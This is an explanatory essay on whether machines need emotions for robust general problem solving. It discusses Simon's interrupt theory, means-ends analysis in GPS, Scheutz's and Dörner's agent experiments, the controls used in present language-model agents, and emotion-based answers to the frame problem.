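# Are Emotions Needed for Robust General Problem Solving?

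## What the question means

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), psychology and the philosophy of mind ask whether a machine needs emotions to think well. The question is about general problem solvers, which are systems meant to handle many kinds of problems, including new ones. Some argue that emotions keep human thought flexible by interrupting plans, marking what matters, cutting deliberation short and signaling when an effort is hopeless. Others reply that ordinary control mechanisms can do each of these jobs.

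A very short program shows what worries the first camp. Herbert Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) gives instructions for walking the length of a block: step with the left foot, step with the right, check for the end of the block, and if it has not come, repeat. If a fence blocks the pavement, the program will keep stepping against it until somebody cuts the power, because its only rule for stopping is to reach the end of the block. A human pedestrian would be annoyed within seconds and would look for a way round. The annoyance may help prompt that search, though a line of code that counts failed steps might do just as well.

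### GPS and Neisser's complaint

Simon had helped to design the best-known early attempt at generality. Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, set out the project that became the General Problem Solver (GPS) of 1959. Its method, means-ends analysis, runs in a cycle:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick out a difference.
2. Find an operator, meaning a permitted action, that reduces differences of that kind.
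3. If the operator applies, carry it out and return to step 1.
4. If it does not apply yet, make the missing condition a new subgoal and run the whole cycle on that.

Suppose a robot has to get into a locked room. The difference between its current state and its goal is its location, the operator is going through the door, and the missing condition is having the key. If the key is inside the room, getting it requires being in the room, which was the original goal. Unless the program compares each new subgoal with those it is already pursuing, it will loop forever.

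Even without such a loop, the search grows explosively. With ten actions available at every step, a twelve-step solution is one of 10¹² possible sequences, and a machine testing a million sequences a second needs about twelve days to try them all. At eighteen steps it needs about 32,000 years. GPS therefore relied on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for discarding most sequences without examining them. But a heuristic helps only if it keeps the relevant sequences. In *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, the philosopher William Seager points out that handing the choice of heuristics to another program like GPS starts another explosive search. This is one form of the frame problem, the problem of knowing what is relevant without examining everything. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), an essay by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, compares the heuristic search in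 GPS to climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upward. The climber can get stuck on a small peak, where every step leads down, and never reach the summit.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser thought something more basic was missing. In a 1963 article in *Science*, which Simon quotes at length, Neisser named three features of human thought that he found in no existing or planned program. Human thinking is part of a process of growth. It begins "in an intimate association with emotions and feelings" and never entirely loses that association. And almost everything people do serves several motives at once.

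Simon conceded that this described the programs of the day. Emotions played almost no role in them, and most appeared to run on a single top-level goal. But he did not concede that the approach was at fault. He argued that a program can serve many motives without emotion, because a goal can be a set of tests that a solution has to pass. Chess programs already weighed the protection of pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move. He gave emotion the narrower job of interrupting a plan when something urgent comes up. On his account, the lack of multiple motives and the lack of emotion are separate criticisms, and the first was fairly easy to address. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, however, cites theories that connect the two by holding that emotions exist partly to decide which goal to pursue when an agent's needs conflict.

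### Traps, brittleness, emotions and feelings

The fence, the key and the small peak are all logical traps, states that a system cannot leave by following its own rules. Loops, dead ends and endless deliberation are also traps.

Brittleness is a different fault, in which a system fails sharply when conditions differ slightly from those it was built or trained for. Seager gives the example of an image recognition program from the 2010s that correctly labelled pictures of a volcano, some foxes, some bananas, an ambulance and an abaya. After researchers altered the pictures in ways that people can hardly see, the program labelled all five as a boletus mushroom. The related term out-of-distribution describes inputs unlike the data or situations in a system's training. For example, a driving program trained on dry motorways with freshly painted lanes meets such inputs when it first drives in snow.

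Even a good argument that emotions free people from loops does not yet show that they would make a machine robust, because robustness also requires handling other faults. The walker at the fence produces evidence of failure with every step, and frustration, or a counter, could respond to it. The mislabelled volcano produces no such evidence, so nothing would trigger a signal for giving up unless some other part of the system registered the error.

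An emotion here means a state that arises from an appraisal of a situation and changes attention, priorities and readiness to act. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion or of a bodily state. An emotion-like regulator is a mechanism that does one of the control jobs that emotions do in humans, whether or not anything is felt. In *Agents with or without Emotions?*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz (2002) makes a similar distinction based on what a machine's design must include. To have an emotion, the machine needs processes such as appraisal. To have a feeling, it must also represent parts of itself and monitor those representations. Being aware of the feeling requires still more.

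A regulator can be very simple. In a later paper, Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, describes a robot that must decide whether to go on asking for directions in a place too noisy for its speech recognition. The robot keeps two numbers between 0 and 1: P, which rises with success, and N, which rises with failure. Each failure adds (1 − N) × *inc* to N, where *inc* is a step size. Before each attempt the robot works out an expected utility

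u = a·p·b − c, where a = 1 + P² − N²,

p is the probability of success, b the benefit and c the cost. Take p = 0.5, b = 10, c = 3 and *inc* = 0.3, start both numbers at zero, and ignore the slow decay that Scheutz builds in. The utility begins at 2 and falls to 1.55, 0.70 and −0.16 over three failures, at which point the robot stops asking. With *inc* = 0.1 it stops only after the tenth.

The walker at the fence lacked this mechanism, which can work without any feeling of discouragement. But it is crude because N lumps all failures together, so a robot that has just dropped a cup also lowers its estimate of how likely asking for directions is to work. Scheutz calls such a mechanism a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for an accurate record of how often each action succeeds. A machine that can keep that record would do better to use it.

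### Four meanings of "needed"

The philosopher Aaron Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, suspects that much of the dispute is verbal. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, then the claim that intelligence needs emotions is empty, since nobody doubts that action requires motives. If the word means the states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, he thinks the claim is false, because such disruptions can get in the way of sensible decisions. The definition above lies between these extremes and leaves something to argue about. But "needed" is ambiguous too. It can mean any of the following:

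- No general problem solver is possible without emotions.
- No general problem solver with limited time and memory is possible without them.
- Emotions are one useful design among several.
- Emotions are a by-product of other machinery that a general problem solver needs.

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa comes close to saying that no general problem solver is possible without emotions. In a 2017 paper that MindBlog (2017) quotes, he treats the need for emotion as settled and argues that designers should integrate it with every component of an intelligent agent. In *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling*, an Orbiter essay for general readers, he doubts that true intelligence can exist without emotion. By true intelligence he means the kind that humans recognise as their own, not the kind that wins at chess or Go. This qualification is risky because, if human-like emotion is part of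 what people recognise, the claim is true by definition and is no evidence that solving problems requires emotion.

If the claim that emotions are needed is about performance, it could in principle be refuted by one system that handles many kinds of new problems and has no state that fits the definition of emotion. Sloman points out that a single example proves that something can occur, though he adds that checking the description of the example may be hard. Supporting the claim is much harder. Any number of emotionless programs may fail for reasons unrelated to emotion, so a defender has to show that whatever makes robust general problem solving possible must amount to an emotion. In *Getting Emotional* (2018), a reply to Pessoa, the philosophy blog Conscious Entities reported never having heard of a practical problem in AI that seemed to need an emotional response. That is some evidence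 that emotions aren't necessary, but weaker evidence that they aren't useful, since engineers may not have tried using them.

The claim about limited time and memory is more plausible. Exhaustive search can work without heuristics or emotions if it has 32,000 years, but real agents have far less time. To test the claim, an experimenter has to account for the resources each design uses. Scheutz proposes dividing performance by cost for a stated task and environment. The cost includes maintaining a design's components, running its processes, and starting or interrupting them. For example, a chess program that searches many moves ahead may win more games than one that uses something like a mood to pick a decent move, but win fewer per unit of computation. The claim would gain support if every design without emotions performed worse at equal cost, and a single one that performed as well would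 refute it.

Scheutz and his collaborators ran comparisons of this kind, and the results fit the more modest claim that emotions are one useful design among several. Their simulated agents foraged, reproduced and competed for food on an unbounded plane, and the usual score was the average number of survivors after many generations. Fear-like control, which pushes an agent away from other agents and obstacles with a force that varies over time, tended to evolve, but anger-like control did not. Very simple route planning did not help enough to justify the resources it used, especially once the experimenters counted the processing it required. So regulators that need little processing can outperform rudimentary planning in a small, dangerous world. We can't draw conclusions from this about tasks that require long plans, and the claim that emotions are useful would no longer be persuasive if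 some ordinary mechanism performed as well as the regulators across environments and processing budgets.

On the by-product view, emotions don't themselves help solve problems but are side effects of mechanisms that do. Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in 1981 that an intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that let a quick, rather stupid process interrupt a slower one, and that such mechanisms make emotional states possible. Sloman complains that many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires the emotional states themselves. Scheutz compares such by-products to computers locking up because every process is waiting for something that another process holds. Engineers don't design the lock-up in, and it does nothing useful. He suggests that guilt and infatuation may arise in a similar way, when the processes that monitor deliberation lose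 control.

The right experiment would block the emotional states and leave the underlying mechanism intact. If performance fell, the states were contributing to it; otherwise they were a by-product. Brain damage seldom affects the states without also affecting the mechanism, which is why Sloman rejects the argument that intelligence must require emotion since some patients lose both abilities together. The two may depend on shared machinery without either depending on the other. If emotions are a by-product, they might appear in every capable machine without helping any of them, so finding them in one would not show that they are useful.

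### Whether feeling adds anything to function

The argument so far has concerned what emotions do. Some critics of AI object instead that machines lack emotional qualia, the conscious experiences of emotion, and so their intelligence will fall short of ours. In *Emotion, Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Jason Megill (2014) finds this objection unpersuasive, though he grants the critics' premise that emotion matters a great deal to human cognition. To illustrate this, he imagines a husband, Baxter, who has no emotions. Baxter stares at the floor instead of attending to his wife, forgets their anniversary and cannot recall the wedding.

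Megill then asks whether the experience of emotion is essential to the abilities that Baxter has lost. He distinguishes four positions and rejects one, largely on empirical grounds. He argues that the other three all allow that a machine without emotional qualia might still have those abilities, even if qualia play an important role in people. Baxter's case is not evidence against this. He lacks all of emotion, including the control of attention and memory, so we cannot tell from his case whether losing the conscious part caused his troubles.

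It would probably be hard to show by experiment that feeling improves problem solving. Two machines with the same functional organisation would give the same answers to every problem even if only one of them felt anything, because a difference in their answers would be a difference in function. Feeling could improve problem solving only if it did some job that no unfelt mechanism could do, and an experimenter would have to rule out every unfelt mechanism that might do that job. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, would deny that two such machines are possible. For them, a machine with a state that plays the full role of fear has fear. Their critics point to the hard problem of consciousness. *Qualia*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, says it remains an open question why experience accompanies information processing at all. That is a serious puzzle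 about consciousness, but it gives no reason to expect an unfeeling machine to get stuck on a problem.

According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingston Man and Antonio Damasio propose machines with an "artificial equivalent of feeling", based on homeostasis, the regulation by which living things keep their internal conditions within a safe range. If such a machine outperformed one without this regulation, the regulation would explain the difference, but whether the machine felt anything would remain open.

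Emotion may also be possible without feeling. Vaidya (2025), in *Can Machines Have Emotions*, argues that a machine with general intelligence could be angry without feeling anything, because it could make the judgements that constitute anger. He denies that any particular feeling or bodily state is essential to anger, citing the way emotions can be regulated. On this argument, general intelligence is enough for anger, so the argument doesn't support the view that a machine needs emotion before it can have general intelligence.

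Thomas Edelson's *Can a System Be Intelligent if It Never Gives a Damn?* (1986) argues that a machine could understand people's emotions without having its own. Edelson took this as his test case because it seems the task most likely to require emotions. He suggested that people understand one another partly by using themselves as models, so a system that did the job as well as people do would know a great deal about motives and emotions and would probably contain a model human that had them. The system itself need not have them. For example, a program that advises a hostage negotiator might run a model of a panicking gunman and predict a rash act from the model's panic, while still giving calm advice. Edelson thought this a relief, since we might prefer machines without such faculties.

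His argument depends on how the parts connect. The negotiator's program stays calm as long as it uses the model's panic only as information about somebody else. If the same model also helped choose the program's own actions, the panic would change the program's priorities and, by the definition above, start to count as the program's own emotion. Language models learn emotion concepts from human writing, so whether those concepts count as the model's own emotions depends on what they do inside the model.

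## Interrupting a plan and giving up on a goal

A problem solver that can do only a few things at a time has to decide when to stop working on one goal and turn to another. In Simon's 1967 theory, most of these decisions follow ordinary stopping rules, and emotion is involved only when something cannot wait.

### Stopping rules and queues

Simon assumed that the human brain is basically a serial processor, which does only a few things at once. In about a tenth of a second, the time a simple reflex takes, its processes affect only about seven familiar items, such as digits or short words. Memorising one pair of nonsense syllables can take 30 seconds, and not much else happens meanwhile. He also argued that any system whose parts work in parallel and depend on one another's results needs a coordinator, which will itself work serially.

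A hierarchy of goals gives such a processor an order of work. The program for walking a block can sit inside a larger program for walking to the 1400 block, which alternates between walking a block and crossing an intersection. The processor works down through the levels until it reaches a step that it can carry out at once, and it keeps its place at every level above. When a subgoal ends, control returns to the program that called for it. Simon lists four rules for ending one:

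- **Achievement:** the program has reached the subgoal, for example by finding a chess move that leads to checkmate.
- **Satisficing:** the result is good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn.
- **Impatience:** a set amount of time has run out, and the program may take the best option it has found so far.
- **Discouragement:** the program has tried a certain set of methods and all of them have failed.

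Here, impatience is a clock and discouragement is a checklist, though both words usually name feelings. The walker at the fence had only the achievement rule, and either the clock or the checklist would stop it from stepping. But giving up on a subgoal helps only if the program one level up can try something else. If the program for reaching the 1400 block calls the walking program again, the walker will go back to the fence.

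Having several goals doesn't require emotion either. A serial processor can test each solution against several criteria. It can also queue its goals, so that a new goal waits until the current one ends. According to Simon, queueing works only if the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each arises well before it becomes a matter of survival. A fixed timetable is enough for regular needs such as sleep.

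### The interrupt

Queues fail when a need becomes urgent in the middle of a long task. Suppose a steam-powered robot is mapping a site. Its need for water rises by 10 points an hour and its need for fuel by 4, both starting from 0, and it breaks down if either reaches 100. If the map takes twelve hours and the robot tries to finish it before doing anything else, it will run out of water after ten hours.

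Simon's remedy is an interrupt system with two requirements. Some process has to watch for urgent conditions almost continuously, either alongside the main task or by taking brief, frequent turns on the same processor. That process must also be able to set the current program aside, whether for good or until the emergency is over. For hunger and thirst, he suggests a drive that grows with the hours of deprivation and a threshold at which it interrupts. The robot's version might look like this:

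```
water_need = 0
fuel_need = 0

at the start of each hour:
    water_need = water_need + 10
    fuel_need = fuel_need + 4

    if water_need >= 70:
        save place in map
        spend the hour fetching water
        water_need = 0
        return to saved place
    else if fuel_need >= 80:
        save place in map
        spend the hour fetching fuel
        fuel_need = 0
        return to saved place
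    else:
        spend the hour mapping
```

The robot maps for six hours, fetches water in the seventh and then resumes mapping where it stopped. It fetches water again in hour 14, fuel in hour 20 and water in hour 21. If finding water or fuel can take up to *s* hours and the need rises by *r* points an hour, the threshold should be no higher than 100 − *rs*. A threshold of 70 therefore allows three hours to find water, and 80 allows five hours to find fuel.

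Simon identifies the interruption mechanism with emotion. He says bodily needs, sudden events such as loud noises, and memories that arouse anxiety can all trigger it. An intense stimulus replaces the current goals with new ones, arouses the body and produces a feeling. He thinks the change of goals comes first, because animals still show normal emotional behaviour after surgeons cut many of the nerve connections that produce bodily arousal.

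But an interrupt alone isn't enough to count as an emotion. A computer's operating system suspends and resumes programs many times a second, and nobody thinks it has emotions. The mapping robot only compares two numbers with two thresholds and makes no wider appraisal of its situation, so it has an emotion-like regulator at most. Simon says his theory probably doesn't cover the intense emotion of listening to music, where no interruption causes the arousal.

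### Learning, and interrupts that do harm

According to Simon, familiar situations arouse less emotion partly because people learn to build more conditions into their ongoing plans, so fewer events need to interrupt them. For example, a novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road. With practice, balancing becomes part of the program for talking while cycling, and the interruptions become rarer. People also learn to respond better to interruptions, so one correction doesn't cause the next emergency. This makes emotion most important in unexpected and unfamiliar circumstances, which a general problem solver has to handle.

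Learning can also go wrong. If an interruption fails to deal with the danger, the pain that follows can make the next response hastier and less suitable. Even a good response fails if the stimulus persists and keeps interrupting it. Simon distinguishes this disruption from ordinary interruption, which he thinks is mostly adaptive. For example, a trained soldier who hears an approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and begins an elaborate, organised series of actions.

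An interrupt can easily create a new logical trap. If the designer of the mapping robot lowers the water threshold from 70 to 5, the robot's need for water will exceed the threshold at the start of every hour. The robot will fetch water all day, map nothing, never reach the line of code about fuel, and break down in hour 25. An interrupt therefore needs a limit on how often it can fire, or some way for a neglected need to gain priority.

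An interrupt also leaves open what the system should do afterwards, and for how long. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) builds on Simon's account by treating emotions as modes that start when a plan's prospects change. If you are home alone watching television and hear a door open, you stay alert for a while instead of just looking up and going back to the programme. On this theory, the emotion maintains the new priority until you deal with it or drop it.

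Different turning points in a plan call for different modes. When something frustrates an active plan, anger leads people to try harder or become aggressive. When a major plan fails, sadness leads them to do nothing or look for a new plan. The theory thus adds to Simon's discouragement rule, which ends a subgoal without distinguishing an obstacle worth trying to overcome from a hopeless goal. But the theory does not by itself enable a machine to make this distinction, because some process must still evaluate the plan before selecting a mode.

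Oatley and Johnson-Laird also explain why a mind might use a crude signal for this job. They model the mind as a collection of semi-independent processors, which can get stuck if two of them are waiting for each other. A high-level process has to interpret a detailed message and work out a response. An emotion signal has no such content, and it spreads through the whole system and puts it straight into one of a few modes. Engineers use the same idea in spacecraft, without emotion. After a serious fault, a probe can enter a safe mode in which it shuts down non-essential equipment, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for instructions.

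### Side effect or component?

In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) start from how motives interact. Fulfilling or violating one motive, even in imagination, can disturb the processes that serve another. Sloman later restated the argument, saying that a robot in a fast-changing world needs quick, crude interrupts, which make emotional states possible. For example, a warehouse robot might have an alarm that stops it whenever something large approaches quickly. The alarm saves it from a forklift truck, but a moving shadow may also set off the alarm and make the robot drop a crate.

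The 1981 paper's conclusion is weaker than its title. Emotional states will be possible in such a robot, but the paper doesn't establish how often they will occur or whether they will help. In an online post from around 1990, Sloman wrote that the necessary mechanisms are only "INCIDENTALLY" capable of generating emotional states. Similarly, a car needs brakes, and one that can brake hard can also skid, but driving doesn't require skidding. This is why Sloman later objected to readers who took the paper as proof that intelligence requires emotion.

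Sloman and Simon both think that an agent with limited resources in an unpredictable world needs interrupts, and a designer who accepted either account would build much the same machine. They differ in what they call emotion. Simon uses the word for the interrupt mechanism itself, so by his definition such an agent needs emotion. Sloman uses it only for states in which one process disturbs another, which the agent doesn't need.

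Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, an IBM research report, disagree with Sloman about the machine as well, and want emotion to be a component of the design. They argue that without an emotion mechanism, a designer would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each, which is hopeless for a system that will face new situations. An emotion mechanism would give all the processes a common signal, and the system could learn from experience what should trigger it.

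Their own design, Joshua Blue, is a network of concepts, each with a valence, a number that marks it as good or bad. The whole system also has a valence, which works like a mood, and activation flows more easily to concepts that match it. A second number, arousal, controls how widely attention spreads and how long concepts stay in the system's equivalent of consciousness. High arousal supplies the urgency, so the designers did not build a separate decision procedure for it. The system starts with only two motives, avoiding pain and seeking pleasure, but the designers expected it to develop more complex emotions as it learned.

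Alvarado and colleagues do not compare Joshua Blue with and without these numbers. Most of their evidence comes from people, including experiments in which changing people's emotional state changed their memory, perception and attention. They also point out that good moods help with some kinds of problem solving, which alarms and conflicts over resources don't explain well. That is a fair objection to a theory that deals only with disturbances, but it leaves open whether a machine needs moods. They concede that Sloman is right to ask what emotion would add once a designer has specified the triggers and responses by hand.

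The IBM researchers' case therefore rests on learning, where the two sides may be talking about different things. The researchers attribute to Sloman the view that emotion has no direct causal role in cognition. But he says in his 2004 paper that emotional states can interfere with sensible decisions, which is a harmful causal role. His argument also doesn't rule out using two numbers to direct attention. It would be more useful to test experimentally whether a general signal of this kind works better than separate priorities that a system learns for each kind of event.

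### Agents with and without emotions

*How to Determine the Utility of Emotions* (Scheutz, 2004) proposes a procedure for such experiments. The researcher first defines an emotion by what an agent's design must contain to support it, then builds agents with and without those components, runs both on the same task across many settings, and compares the results, taking into account how much computation each uses.

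He demonstrates the procedure with simulated agents that have to find food and water among competitors. Some of them have an "anger" circuit, whose output makes them more likely to fight. The output changes at the rate

output × (*g* × *s* − *d*),

where *s* is the signal from bumping into another agent, *g* is the agent's sensitivity to it and *d* is the rate at which anger fades. With *g* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, anger grows by 40 per cent per unit of time, compounded continuously, during contact (*s* = 1) and shrinks by 10 per cent otherwise. It must start above zero, since zero multiplied by anything stays at zero.

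Scheutz counted the survivors after 10,000 cycles and averaged over 40 runs. At their best setting, the angry agents did better than the others, and he concluded that anger was useful for survival in these environments. The evidence is weak because the p-value was just under 0.09, above his own threshold of 0.05, and choosing the best of many settings makes a lucky result more likely. The related evidence from simulated evolution is inconsistent. *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments* gives both fear and anger as examples of states that are likely to evolve, but Scheutz's later summary of that work reports this only for fear.

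The results for simpler drives are stronger. In *Affect and Agent Control*, Scheutz and Sloman found that hunger-like states can control agents effectively and tend to evolve in some competitive environments. In Scheutz's later description, a circuit measured the agent's energy or water level, and its output could evolve to be used in various ways. In every run, the output evolved to strengthen the agent's pull towards food or water as the need grew. These circuits resemble the mapping robot's drives. Oatley and Johnson-Laird classify hunger as a motivation, so they would not call these circuits emotions.

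Another of Scheutz's comparisons tested an ordinary substitute for emotion. When two agents wanted the same food, one kind of agent used a tally of its past wins and losses to decide whether to fight or leave. More of these agents survived than agents of any rival kind, including those with fixed tendencies that resembled anxiety or a taste for conflict. The comparison is somewhat unfair, however, because the tally changed with experience and the tendencies did not. An anxiety level that rose after each defeat might have done much better, though it would also have been similar to a tally.

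A more favourable experiment has the opposite imbalance. In *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, Dörner and Starker tested Psi, a computer model of how people regulate their actions. Psi controlled a robot that had to collect nuggets on an island while finding water and fuel and avoiding damage. The model estimates how unpredictable its surroundings are and how competent it is to deal with them. If its competence suddenly drops, its arousal rises and it perceives, remembers and plans less thoroughly. It then acts quickly and takes risks, which the researchers compare to anger.

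The experiment compared 20 versions of Psi with different emotional settings to the same 20 with arousal and thoroughness fixed at a medium level. The versions with emotional regulation broke down much less often, found far more nuggets, and made fewer failed attempts to handle objects. These differences were highly significant, and the task is closer to general problem solving than a fight over food. But all the emotionless versions used the same fixed level of effort, and a medium level may not have been the best one. The experiment supports adjusting effort to the situation, but it does not show whether Psi's emotions do this better than, say, a planner that works out how much time it has and plans for that long.

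Each of these experiments therefore compares an adaptive regulator with an alternative that adapts less or not at all, and the more adaptive one usually performs better. None compares an emotion-like regulator with an ordinary one that is equally adaptive and uses the same resources.

### Timeouts, exception handlers and step budgets

Present AI agents already contain much of Simon's mechanism under duller names. An agent built on a language model typically works in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Designs vary, but the usual controls correspond to his as follows:

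| Simon's mechanism | Usual counterpart | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | A test that the finished work must pass | Any check on parts of the goal that the test omits |
| Satisficing | A minimum score for stopping | A way to adjust the score to the situation |
| Impatience | A timeout on one operation, or a step budget for the whole task | Any measure of progress |
| Discouragement | A limit on retries | A record of which different methods have failed |
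| Response to an interrupt | An exception handler, which is code that runs when an operation reports an error | A response to events that cause no error |
| Continuous watching | A separate monitoring program, or a user who can break in | Coverage of dangers that nobody anticipated |
| Setting aside and resuming | A saved checkpoint | A check that the old plan still makes sense |

A step budget is the crudest of these controls. An agent with a limit of 50 steps will stop at step 50 whether it has been going in circles since step 5 or is one step from finishing. The budget guarantees that a loop will end but doesn't help the agent find another approach. The agent may do better if the language model reviews the record of its steps and decides to change its approach. That is closer to discouragement as Simon describes it, though it relies on the judgement of the same model that got stuck.

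Exception handlers resemble emotional interrupts more closely, since they break off one activity and start another. But they respond to errors in the current operation, and a door opening while you watch television isn't such an error. Similarly, an agent that is copying files may get no exception until the disk is full and a write fails. A separate program can provide the continuous monitoring and the threshold that Simon asked for, without an emotion, by checking the disk every minute and pausing the copying when the disk is 95 per cent full.

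Resuming a plan is harder than pausing it, because somebody may have edited the files or cancelled the job in the meantime. Scheutz lists what an agent might store about a complex goal such as winning a research grant, including the goal's importance and urgency, the plans for reaching it, whether the agent is still committed to it and when to take it up again. A checkpoint may hold only the agent's place in the work, but a language model can often reconstruct the rest from its record of the task if the record is complete and the model checks it against the current state of the world.

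The main limitation of these controls is that they cannot recognise an emergency their designer did not list. For example, a disk monitor will not react to an email saying that the files are confidential and the copying must stop. A language model could interpret the email and judge that it matters more than the current task, but only if the email reaches the model in time. Passing every event to the model would use up the time that the interrupt was supposed to save, so a fast and fairly crude process has to choose which events to pass on.

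## Finding what is relevant

Choosing which events deserve attention is a case of the frame problem, which also arose when GPS had to choose its heuristics. The problem arises within a plan too, because each action has countless consequences and only a few are worth checking. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) includes in its definition of the problem that relevance depends on context. Some philosophers think people use emotions to solve the frame problem.

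### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduces the problem with a story about a robot named R1. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key and pulls the wagon out before the bomb explodes, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but it has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

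The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off as it starts a proof about how often the wheels will turn. Their third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room putting thousands of irrelevant implications on a list of things to ignore. The designers shout at it to do something, but the bomb goes off again.

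A faster computer is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose R2D1 knows of 1,000 objects with 100 properties each, and needs a millisecond to decide whether a change in one property would matter. Checking every property once would take 100 seconds, which is too long if the bomb explodes in a minute. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in a tenth of a second. But if it also had to check how each change might affect every other, it would have to check ten billion pairs, which would take nearly three hours.

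More knowledge doesn't solve the problem either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has accurate probabilities for everything, including 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon and 0.999996 that there are no live elephants in the room. The robot still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time. The designers also can't just add rules about relevance. Dennett reports Minsky's point that in a system based on logical deduction, every added rule allows more conclusions and removes none. The system would still derive all the useless conclusions, along with statements that they are irrelevant.

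### The problem that logicians solved

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who named the frame problem in 1969, meant something narrower by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules. After you paint an object, it has the new colour, and after you move it, it has the new position. Suppose you paint a red object blue and then move it from the house to the garden. The rules entail that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

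A programmer can add a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object does not change its colour, and another stating that painting it does not change its position. But M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000.

The remedy is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This assumption must be dropped when there is an exception, for example when you move the object into a pot of paint and its color changes. Classical logic can't express such an assumption, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians therefore developed systems in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. The encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved", and Seager agrees.

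That still leaves the general problem of relevance. If a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and assumes that nothing else has moved, it will be wrong about a spoon that was in the cup. Which consequences matter also depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is clear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here. To know which features are relevant, the robot must recognise its context, but it can recognise the context only from features it has already picked out as relevant in some wider context.

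A general problem solver doesn't have to pick out what is relevant every time. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* (Deise, 2008) argues that the philosopher Jerry Fodor relied on a standard of rationality that nobody could meet when he used the frame problem to cast doubt on computational accounts of the mind. Dennett observes that people often overlook obvious flaws in their plans, and suggests that they stay out of trouble partly by checking their progress as they go. That still leaves the question of how people usually notice what matters in situations far more varied than R1's.

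### De Sousa's answer

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa described the difficulty as a paradox, because we seem to need to examine everything to find out what we may ignore. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), he proposed that emotions spare us this examination. Majeed's *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* reports his view that an emotion narrows down which facts a creature considers, which conclusions it draws from them and which courses of action it treats as open.

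Majeed gives the example of a lover of beauty who walks down a dark alley. Normally she would admire the reflection of a streetlamp on the wet pavement, but fear draws her attention to an unfamiliar noise. She wonders whether somebody is following her and thinks of walking faster or turning back, without first considering and rejecting the idea of photographing the pavement.

De Sousa compared this to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. Philosophers call such a process encapsulated, meaning that your other knowledge doesn't affect it. De Sousa thought emotions temporarily imitate this encapsulation. People learn which emotion fits which kind of situation from what he called paradigm scenarios, first in early childhood and later through stories and art.

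Majeed thinks the comparison is partly misleading. Emotions direct attention because they represent things as good or bad, and they can do this even when beliefs influence the emotions. Encapsulation mainly prevents beliefs from overriding the emotion, so the woman in the alley can't talk herself into focusing on the pavement instead.

Seager thinks that emotions make features of a situation appear to matter, much as vision makes surfaces appear coloured. A pilot who sees a red warning light feels terror at once, without first working out that the light means danger. In Seager's view, the mind projects this value onto the world, but the value corresponds to real ways the surroundings can benefit or harm an animal. If he is right, a creature with emotions doesn't need to list irrelevant facts as R2D1 does, because it never considers most of them.

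Seager's account depends on emotions pointing to what is really relevant. He admits that this is a "big assumption" and that nobody can yet explain in detail how the brain does it.

### Whether emotion detects relevance or assumes it

The warning light frightens the pilot only because she has learned what it means and recognises that she is flying. The same light in a museum display wouldn't frighten her. So something apparently identifies the situation before her fear begins.

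Ransom's main objection in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* is that emotions can't tell us which context we are in, because the emotional value of a thing depends on its context. A knife is useful when you are cooking and a threat in other circumstances. She also cites Darwin's observation that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor beards usually are. She argues that emotions can help only after we know the context, by narrowing down what to consider. Damasio's theory of somatic markers, in which learned bodily signals tag options as good or bad, describes this kind of help.

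Ransom discusses a possible exception, a rabbit's fear of hawks, which seems to work without context because the rabbit runs whatever it was doing before. She replies that few things have such a fixed meaning for humans, and that a reflex isn't the flexible behaviour that needs explaining. Barth, in *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?*, goes further and concludes that anything that depends on context can play at most a trivial part in a solution.

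That conclusion seems too strong, because a mind can recognise a situation in stages. *The frame problem in cognition, emotions, and decision-making* (Silenzi, 2026) discusses a diner who is reading a menu when an alarm sounds and smoke appears outside the window. A crude association between smoke and danger could cause some fear, which could make the diner look more closely and see whether the building is on fire or somebody is having a barbecue. The fear would help to identify the context, although the diner would have to detect the smoke first.

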